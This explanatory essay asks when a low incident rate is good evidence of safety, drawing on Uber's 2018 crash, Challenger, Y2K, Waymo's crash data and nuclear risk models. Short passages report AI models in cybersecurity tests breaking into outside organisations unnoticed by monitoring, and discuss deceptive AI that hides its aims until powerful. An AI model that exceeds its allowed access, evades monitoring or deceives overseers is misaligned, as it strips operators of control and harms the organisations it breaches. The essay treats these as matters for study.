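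In a well-known experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people performed two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. People who had several things to do apparently stopped checking a system once its behaviour became predictable.

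In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

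The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and act in time.

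An operator's own experience is a poor guide to how much she is needed. If one trip in 1,000 required her to prevent a serious crash, she would have a 93 per cent chance of completing 73 trips without having to prevent one. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that it was handing back control, and she took over within three seconds. That may have made it seem reasonable to wait for an alert, but when the crash came, the car gave none until 0.2 seconds before impact.

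The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. That diagnosis is plausible, but nobody knows whether she had become less attentive over those 73 trips or had been watching television since the beginning. Although Uber kept video of its operators, investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

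Uber had also gone from two people per car to one about five months earlier. It said it did this because it wanted to run more cars and a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of making notes. A good record may also have made the decision easier, but the NTSB reports no evidence of that. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car and added a camera that sounds an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

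### Trusting AI agents

People who use AI agents for programming face a similar choice between approving each action and letting the agent proceed on its own. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. People who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

That is what complacency would look like, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be safer than clicking "approve" on everything without reading it. It could also be more dangerous if the worst actions happen too fast to interrupt. The figures don't show which, because they don't include how many harmful actions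 each group missed. The experienced group would also be missing anyone who gave up on the product after a bad experience.

A 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers points more clearly towards complacency. They asked 319 people who used generative AI at work about 936 tasks. The more confident people were in the AI's ability to do a task, the less critical thinking they said they had done. But people may be right to check less when a tool is good at something, and the survey relied on self-reports. A better test would plant rare errors in an agent's work, as the 1993 experiment did with the engine gauges, and measure how many of those errors people catch after weeks without one.

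### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Space shuttles had flown 24 earlier missions without losing a crew.

Engineers had known about damaged O-rings since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but each time a shuttle came back safely, NASA and the company that made the boosters became more willing to accept the damage. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People see something unexpected, find that nothing terrible follows, and gradually start to treat it as normal.

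The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how officials interpreted O-ring damage from an earlier flight. Gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load has no safety factor at all. Nobody understood what controlled the damage, so nobody could predict that it would stop at a third on the next flight.

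He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.79, so the flights should hardly have changed anyone's mind. By the exact version of the rule of three, they were consistent with a risk as high as 12 per cent. The record of other rockets was a better guide. NASA's range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that great care might bring this to slightly below 1 in 100.

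The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

The O-ring damage was also evidence of danger. The commission found damaged O-rings on all four flights with the coldest joints and on only three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3 per cent. The launch was much colder than any earlier one, and engineers at the booster company argued against it the night before. But the people discussing temperature left out the flights without damage, most of which had been warm, so the pattern was hard to see.

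Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. At first, an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time of the earliest crack. They also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI company could produce a clean record in the same way, by counting an agent's unauthorised action as an incident only if a customer loses money.

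Challenger illustrates the loop but can't show how much of the drift came from past success, because NASA was also under pressure to launch more often. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analysis, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. If she is right, telling them to "be more careful" might not have helped much.

### Calm markets

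Case studies of disasters leave out the organisations that had a quiet period and came to no harm. Economists can avoid this problem by studying every quiet period in a large dataset. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tests the economist Hyman Minsky's claim that "stability is destabilizing", meaning that calm encourages people to take risks which later cause a crisis. It uses stock market prices for 60 countries over as many as 211 years, covering 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises.

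One study measured volatility, or how much a country's share prices fluctuated in a year, and compared it with the country's own recent trend. The level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. The effect was largest after five years of low volatility, when each 1 per cent below trend was associated with a 1.01 per cent rise in the probability of a crisis.

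Danielsson and colleagues also looked for the steps in between. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, lending grew unusually fast after long calm periods. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, banks increased their leverage, meaning they held more assets for every dollar of their own capital. Overconfidence may explain some of this, but some of it is automatic. Banks put recent volatility into the formulas that limit their risk, so a calm market lets them take bigger positions. Similarly, a company that sets the number of human reviewers for its AI agents according to last quarter's incidents would automatically cut reviewers after a quiet quarter.

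The study covers many crises, so its result is less likely to be a coincidence. A note from the Federal Reserve (2018) points out that anyone can find a measure that would have predicted the 2008 crisis, because there are many measures to try and only one event to match. But the study can't prove that calm causes crises. A lending boom could keep share prices steady for a few years before it collapses, in which case the calm would be a symptom of the boom. The link was also weaker before the First World War, when stock markets mattered less to the economy.

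Even if calm periods cause financial crises, it's not obvious that AI works the same way. Banks can double their lending within a few years, and when they fail, the losses spread to banks that have lent to them. An office that stops checking a chatbot's summaries mostly increases its own risk.

### The preparedness paradox

Precautions look unnecessary when they work, which is known as the preparedness paradox. If a city builds a flood wall and never floods, some residents will ask why they paid for it. AIHA compares the situation to an old joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and thinks it works because there are no elephants around. Most people have never had a serious accident, so safety precautions look as useless to them as the finger-snapping.

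When a good precaution is in place, a low incident count is about equally likely whether the danger was large or imaginary, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The count therefore can't justify either removing the precaution or keeping it. Anyone who defends a safeguard by saying "nothing has gone wrong since we introduced it" needs some idea of what would have happened without it.

People still argue about whether the year 2000 computer bug was a serious threat. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent years repairing them. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. When 2000 arrived, there were no plane crashes or long power cuts, and many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

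Some systems failed. The Pentagon could not process information from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff took months to notice, so the record on 1 January did not include this harm.

Critics of the spending reasonably pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than Britain or the United States and also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for many systems it would have been better to wait and fix whatever broke.

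Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had already made for everyone else. The computer scientist Martyn Thomas insisted that the danger was real and that the repairs had averted it. He had worked on the problem as a consultant, which gave him a professional stake in that conclusion but also first-hand knowledge of the code.

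The estimated benefit of repairs depends heavily on how one adjusts for reliance on computers. Suppose a country that repaired nothing had 100 failures, and one that repaired a lot had 50. Without any adjustment, the repairs seem to have prevented half the failures. If the first country relied on computers only a fifth as much as the second, the second would have had 500 failures without repairs, so the repairs prevented 90 per cent.

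The most useful evidence came from tests before the deadline, in which programmers set clocks forward on unrepaired systems. Some payment and billing systems failed, and repairing them was clearly worthwhile. Those failures don't show that every office needed to check its fax machine. The repairs to important systems were probably necessary, and a fair amount of the other work was probably wasted, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

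An AI company can similarly switch off a safeguard in a sealed test environment and count the resulting incidents, which risks much less harm than switching it off for customers.

### Safeguards that AI developers relaxed

There are few documented cases in which an AI developer loosened a safeguard and gave a lack of harm as a reason. The clearest is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI announced the model, which wrote convincing text, in February, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model in November, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

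Besides considering the quiet record, the company had studied the risks with outside researchers, and it openly reported that people could adapt the model to write extremist propaganda. The decision looks right in hindsight, since no known disaster followed. A staged release is a sensible way to use a quiet record, as long as somebody looks for misuse at each stage. It works less well if the largest model can do something that none of the smaller ones could.

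A later case is closer to the preparedness paradox. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about users' mental health. He said it could now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. The record was not quiet, since two months earlier a family had sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, but Altman argued that things had improved. Relaxing the restrictions made sense if the new tools had caused the improvement, but would undo it if the restrictions had. His announcement did not include data showing which was responsible.

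Governments have usually given reasons other than a low incident rate for loosening rules. When President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, he called existing policies barriers to innovation. A lack of visible disasters probably made the revocation easier politically, but this is a guess.

### Quiet periods without complacency

People don't always respond to safety by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with seat belts and other protection would drive more dangerously and cancel out the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in 2003 and found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. Seat belts differ from a quiet record, but both arguments depend on people taking less care when they feel safer.

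Managers can also affect how an organisation responds to success. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA staff recorded near misses better and used them more when leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance. The shuttle Columbia launched in 2003, during a period when staff reported few near misses. Foam had come off on earlier flights that landed safely. On this flight, a piece hit the wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return.

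Airlines are the most encouraging example. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied US carriers between 1990 and 2007, when crashes were already rare. They warned that success tends to make organisations complacent, because they settle into routines and stop looking for improvements. Yet they found that airlines continued to learn from accidents and from near misses in which the danger was obvious. They found no such learning from near misses in which the danger was less obvious.

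## When a clean record is good evidence of safety

People board airliners partly because so few crash, and that is a good reason. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, mostly in aircraft types with years of service, and nobody can hide a crash. The worst accidents usually destroy one or two aircraft, and airlines tend to see many lesser failures of the same kind first.

A long record of real use covers both hazards and safeguards that nobody thought of. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, but someone who had never seen a road might predict that letting millions of people steer heavy machines past each other at speed would kill most of them within a month. Even a sensible-sounding theory is wrong if it implies a death rate far above the recorded one.

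### Four conditions

A low incident rate is good evidence of low future risk when four conditions hold:

1. Exposure is large compared with how rare the harm is.
2. The system and the setting stay much the same.
3. Somebody would notice the harm and record it.
4. The worst losses have a limit, or smaller losses of the same kind would come first.

Suppose a company's AI agent issues refunds of up to $100. Staff check 30,000 refunds and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, at most about 1 refund in 10,000 is wrong, so if the agent handles a million refunds next year, the company should expect to lose no more than about $10,000. It can conclude this without knowing how the agent works, and anyone who still thinks the agent is a serious danger needs a specific reason.

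The conclusion is weaker when these conditions don't hold. If the staff catch only half of all mistakes, the limit doubles to $20,000. If the developer replaces the model, the 30,000 refunds may provide little evidence about the new one. And if a single fault could make every refund wrong on the same day, a $100 cap on each refund doesn't cap the total, though a daily spending limit would.

### Waymo on city streets

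Waymo's driverless taxis come closer to meeting these conditions than most AI systems. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes they had on surface streets (not freeways) with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

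| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82 per cent |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82 per cent |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95 per cent |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. Even in the rarest category, which had three crashes, the 95 per cent upper limit is just under eight, still about 87 per cent fewer than human drivers would have.

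The human figures are less certain than Waymo's. Drivers fail to report many minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing ones. It also weights the human rate toward the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Both adjustments are reasonable, and they make Waymo look better by comparison.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies must file and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They thought a reasonable person would not have called about 78 per cent of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes than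 human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

One estimate of the human injury rate was 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo's estimate was 3.77. Waymo's own vehicles had a rate of 0.67, which is 55 per cent below even the lower human estimate. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes injuries too slight for a police report.

IIHS judged the crashes independently, but Waymo supplied the mileage and filed the crash reports. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. But empty cars can't account for most of the gap, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell just as much.

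In January 2026, Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* quoted an expert who found the numbers promising but had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endangered people 80 to 90 per cent less often than human drivers on a wide range of measures. The IIHS study, published in July, supplied much of the analysis that Zipper's expert had found lacking. On injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most, the evidence now favours The Argument's position. The institute's president still restricted his conclusion to safety "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

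Waymo changes its software often, so its 271 million miles combine many versions, but the results have been steady enough that this isn't a serious problem. Teoh and colleagues list earlier studies that found crash rates 64 and 55 per cent below those of human drivers, not far from their own figure of 68 per cent. The record also held up in a new city, Atlanta, where Waymo reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. Waymo also reported no serious crashes there, when a typical driver would have averaged 1.2, but a driver with exactly that average would have none 30 per cent of the time.

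### Deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 in their 50 million miles. They had none, which would happen a third of the time even if they were exactly as deadly as human drivers.

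More miles have strengthened the evidence a little. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos over the fleet's nearly 200 million miles. In one, a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo giving way to a pedestrian, and a third vehicle then killed him. Human drivers would have had about four fatal crashes over that distance, but a fleet with the human rate would still have two or fewer about one time in five.

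Waymo was not at fault in either case, so one could count only the deaths its cars caused, which gives zero. The human figure would then also have to exclude deaths in which the driver was blameless. If those were half of the four, human drivers would have caused about two, and equally safe cars would cause none about 12 per cent of the time by luck. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August, that raises the same problem of what to count.

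The death record therefore favours Waymo but isn't conclusive. The fleet has driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. There are better reasons to expect fewer deaths. Crashes involving Waymo's cars have caused very few serious injuries, and the cars don't drink, text or speed, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are the company's own, but together with the injury data they make a lower death rate likely.

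### Freeways

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo emphasised that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

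That is true but irrelevant, because the state acted on near misses, and the problem had come back after Waymo tried to correct it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026. Waymo also stopped them in its other markets. According to the car site Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet.

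The 82 per cent figure excludes freeways, so it can't be used to settle the state's concern. The freeway incidents don't show that the figure is wrong, either. A car may handle junctions very well and still misread a row of cones at 65 miles per hour, a speed at which a mistake does more damage. In the IIHS study, 14 per cent of crashes that happened while the automated car was stationary were serious enough to report, compared with 6 of the 11 that happened while it was travelling at 45 miles per hour or more.

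### Chatbots and agents

The same company's record can thus provide strong evidence of safety for one harm and little evidence for another. These differences are even wider among chatbots and AI agents.

| | Exposure | Stability | Detection | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: injuries on city streets | Large | Good so far | Good | Limited, and small crashes come first |
| Waymo: freeways | Small | New setting | Good | Limited, but worse than on streets |
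| Chatbots: everyday errors | Very large | Models change often | Mixed | Usually small |
| Chatbots: help with weapons | Few relevant attempts | Each model may differ | Poor | Enormous |
| Agents with narrow permissions | Often large | Good if the company keeps one version | Good if staff check the logs | The company can cap it |
| Agents with broad access | Growing fast | Poor | Doubtful | Hard to limit |

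The low incident rate is good evidence that everyday chatbot errors don't commonly cause serious harm. So many people ask chatbots for recipes, summaries and help with spreadsheets that such harm would be hard to miss. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that ordinary use would quickly lead to disaster should have changed their mind.

Harm is much less likely to be detected when it happens in private. For conversations about suicide in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply about 330,000 bad responses for each matching entry in the AI Incident Database. Most of those responses may have led to no injury, so the database probably records a larger share of the harm than of the bad responses, but nobody knows how much larger.

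For biological weapons, the strength of a clean record depends on how often people with the will, money and laboratory skills to carry out an attack have tried to do so. Such attempts may be very rare, in which case years without an attack are weak evidence about how much a new model would help the next attacker.

An agent that files invoices under a spending limit can meet all four conditions, but one with broad access to company systems currently meets none of them reliably. The UK institute's network tests showed that one model's record may be weak evidence of how its successor will behave, and Anthropic's routine monitoring missed all four of its models' intrusions. Companies can partly address these problems through the permissions they set. If a company starts an agent on small, reversible tasks and checks the logs, the resulting record will be useful evidence about the agent's safety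 later.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor think most organisations will do roughly that. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything, while people stayed in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the building of products and the decision to use them. Methods can improve quickly, but product development and adoption are slow where errors can do serious harm. The paper reports that about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating who will commit a crime, mostly relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution was justified. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases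 in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection.

Waymo fits this account well. The project began before 2020, and its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Each expansion relied on the record from the one before.

The essay applies the same reasoning to catastrophe. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system important decisions until it had done well on unimportant ones. If a robot sent to the shop stole paperclips, it would soon be sent back for repair. In effect, they claim that small failures come before large ones because organisations insist on trying systems on minor decisions first.

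That seems right for clumsy systems, but less so for a system that is waiting for a larger opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. For dangers that nobody can foresee, they recommend resilience, which means taking steps now to help society cope with them. Their examples of defences include better cybersecurity and screening purchases of ingredients for biological weapons.

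The events of 2026 only partly support this view. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four intrusions all happened during tests, so slow adoption by customers did not prevent them. On the other hand, Hugging Face announced an intrusion three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, which supports their advice to put defences outside the AI system. That advice depends on organisations having such defences, and two of those that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions.

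### The charge of crying wolf

Many people draw a blunter conclusion from the low incident rate. For example, at a New York Times event in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

How much a clean record discredits people who warned of disaster depends on how likely they said it was. Suppose someone had said before each of ten releases that it had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If those forecasts were correct, there would still be a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten caused one. The forecaster may therefore have been right, although a sensible one would lower the estimate for the eleventh release. If the forecast had been 50 per cent each time, the chance of ten releases without a disaster would be about one in a thousand, and people would be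 right to stop listening to the forecaster.

Many of the warnings that critics call failed predictions were requests for caution. The open letter of March 2023, for example, asked laboratories to pause for six months but gave no date for a catastrophe. Requests for caution can still be poorly designed. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict controls for models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, but models already in public use had passed that threshold. Safety advocates also can't answer every charge of failed prediction by pointing out that they never named a date, because a warning with neither a date nor a probability can't be refuted and is uninformative for the same reason.

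GPT-2 is the usual example. When OpenAI held back the full model in February 2019, it listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses, and said it was not sure withholding the model was right. Journalists exaggerated this in headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release". After the full release in November, none of the listed harms appeared on a scale that anyone could attribute to GPT-2. The warning was wrong about that model, although criminals now use AI for scams and impersonation. OpenAI should get only partial credit for predicting those harms, because it had said it was worried about releasing GPT-2, and the harms came years later from much better models.

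The forecasts about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were more confident, and they did worse. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and its report linked this risk to AI and the coming elections. There were real cases, including a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 political uses of AI that Wired had collected and found that half were not meant to deceive.

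Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers saw on its platforms. Precautions may also have helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone who wanted a fake could use other software, so the refusals are unlikely to be the main reason so little went wrong. The forecasters had expected AI to make lies much more effective, but plenty of people were already willing to believe crude ones.

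Recorded deepfake incidents of all kinds rose steeply over the same period. People who warned about deepfakes in general were right, although those who expected deepfakes to swing elections in 2024 were, as far as anyone can tell, wrong. If the two predictions are treated as one, both sides can say they were right.

### What would lower the estimate

A deeper complaint is that, for some fears about AI, no behavior would count as evidence against them. If an AI system misbehaves, that shows it is dangerous, but if it behaves well, it may be hiding its intentions until it is powerful enough to act. Yudkowsky's proof shows that if bad news would raise an estimate of risk, good news has to lower it, so people have no reason to take seriously an estimate that never falls.

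This complaint doesn't refute the fear of a patient, deceptive system, but a clean record can't support that fear. Such a system would produce a clean record, and so would a harmless one, so we can't use the record to tell them apart. Someone who fears deception therefore can't dismiss the record as meaningless and also treat it as a sign of deception. All the support for the fear has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on how training shapes a model's goals.

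Those experiments must also be capable of lowering a worried person's estimate of the risk. Before seeing the results, that person should be able to say, for example, that they will halve their estimate if researchers give the next three generations of models convincing opportunities to seize forbidden access, and methods that catch deliberately planted deception find none. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for much the same thing. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's own aims lead to disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out, as further measurements did for an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth.

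Predictions written down in advance can show that both sides were wrong, when each might otherwise claim that the result supported them. Suppose two people had guessed, before Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests, how often its models broke into outside organisations. A pessimist says once in 1,000 runs and an optimist says once in a million. In 141,006 runs, the pessimist expects about 141 intrusions and the optimist expects none. The search found six runs with intrusions, affecting three organisations. The pessimist's guess was far too high. If the optimist were right, the chance of at least three separate intrusions would be less than 1 in 2,000, though a shared fault in the test set-up makes that figure too low.

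The reassuring view, that AI is normal technology, must also be testable. If its supporters dismiss every break-in as a configuration error and every new ability as a benchmark score, no evidence can count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer a test. They wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks and that the speed of adoption would be a key indicator. If hospitals, banks or power companies gave AI agents control of important systems within a year or two, without a long record on smaller jobs, their forecast would have failed on its most important point.

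### The price of false alarms

Mistaken warnings can do harm because people act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear power, where a public backlash over safety severely held back the technology in many countries. They fear something similar if governments try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Doing so might help contain a superintelligent system, but if no such system is coming, it would concentrate wealth and power without that benefit. It could also leave defenders without tools for finding security flaws, while determined attackers built their own.

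Waymo's record allows a rough estimate of the harm from excessive caution. In June 2026 the company estimated that its cars were preventing one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days. If regulators had banned the whole service for a year and human drivers had covered the same miles, there would have been about 45 more such crashes. The figure would be lower if some of those trips had not been taken. A RAND study that Waymo cites likewise concluded that, over the long run, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

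OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, by contrast, delayed researchers' and developers' access to one text generator by about nine months. If that was a mistake, it was a minor one. California's freeway ban also does fairly little harm, because it covers the roads where Waymo's record is thin and lets the cars keep driving on the streets where the record is strong.

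## Estimating risk before the incidents arrive

California could judge Waymo's freeway driving by its cars' record on freeways. A regulator looking at a new kind of reactor, or a new AI model, may have no such record. Engineers then work out the steps that would have to lead to an accident and estimate the chance of each one, because the steps are usually far more common than the accident.

Nuclear power was an early large test of this approach. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of coolant, along with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people. According to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact ...". Nobody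 could check the experts' figure by testing individual parts, such as pumps or valves.

### Event trees and fault trees

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, used diagrams such as event trees instead of a poll. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works. Each path ends either in a safe shutdown or in some degree of damage.

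A fault tree works backward from one failure, such as "no water from the emergency pumps", to its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur for the failure to happen, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. Analysts use fault trees to work out how likely each safeguard in the event tree is to fail.

Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump stops once a year. The reactor has three backup pumps. Any one of them can cool it, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the event tree has four paths.

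| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| First backup works | 99 per cent |
| First fails, second works | 0.99 per cent |
| First two fail, third works | 0.0099 per cent |
| All three fail | 0.0001 per cent, or 1 in a million |

If its three pumps fail independently, the reactor should overheat once in a million years. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a power supply that all three share. Each pump still fails one time in 100, but the power supply fails one time in 1,000 and stops all of them. The chance that all three fail is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the original estimate.

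| Share of each pump's failures with a common cause | Chance that all three pumps fail | The same with a fourth pump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Testing each pump separately can't show which row is right, because each pump fails once in 100 tests in all four rows. A fourth pump is worth having only if the top row is right. If one of the other rows is right, the engineers should buy a second power supply instead.

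Common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards, are a known problem at nuclear plants. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at Fukushima.

### After Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted.

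American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. If the study's figure was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was 2 per cent. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the chance was 33 per cent, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about 17 to 1. This comparison overstates the evidence against the study's figure a little, because the melting stopped partway. The containment building held and little radiation escaped, which fitted the study's finding that most core melts would harm few people.

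The accident reduced confidence in the risk estimate but strengthened the case for the method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators had mostly checked plants against a fixed list of severe accidents. That approach had struggled to predict a chain of equipment faults and human errors, the kind of sequence an event tree can represent well.

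### Counting the accidents that almost happened

Lewis's panel had also recommended studying real events that could have led to an accident. One such event occurred in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators closed it off in time. In the summer of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study such "precursors".

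Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 precursors. For each, they used event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event with a one-in-100 chance of ending in severe core damage then counts as a hundredth of an accident.

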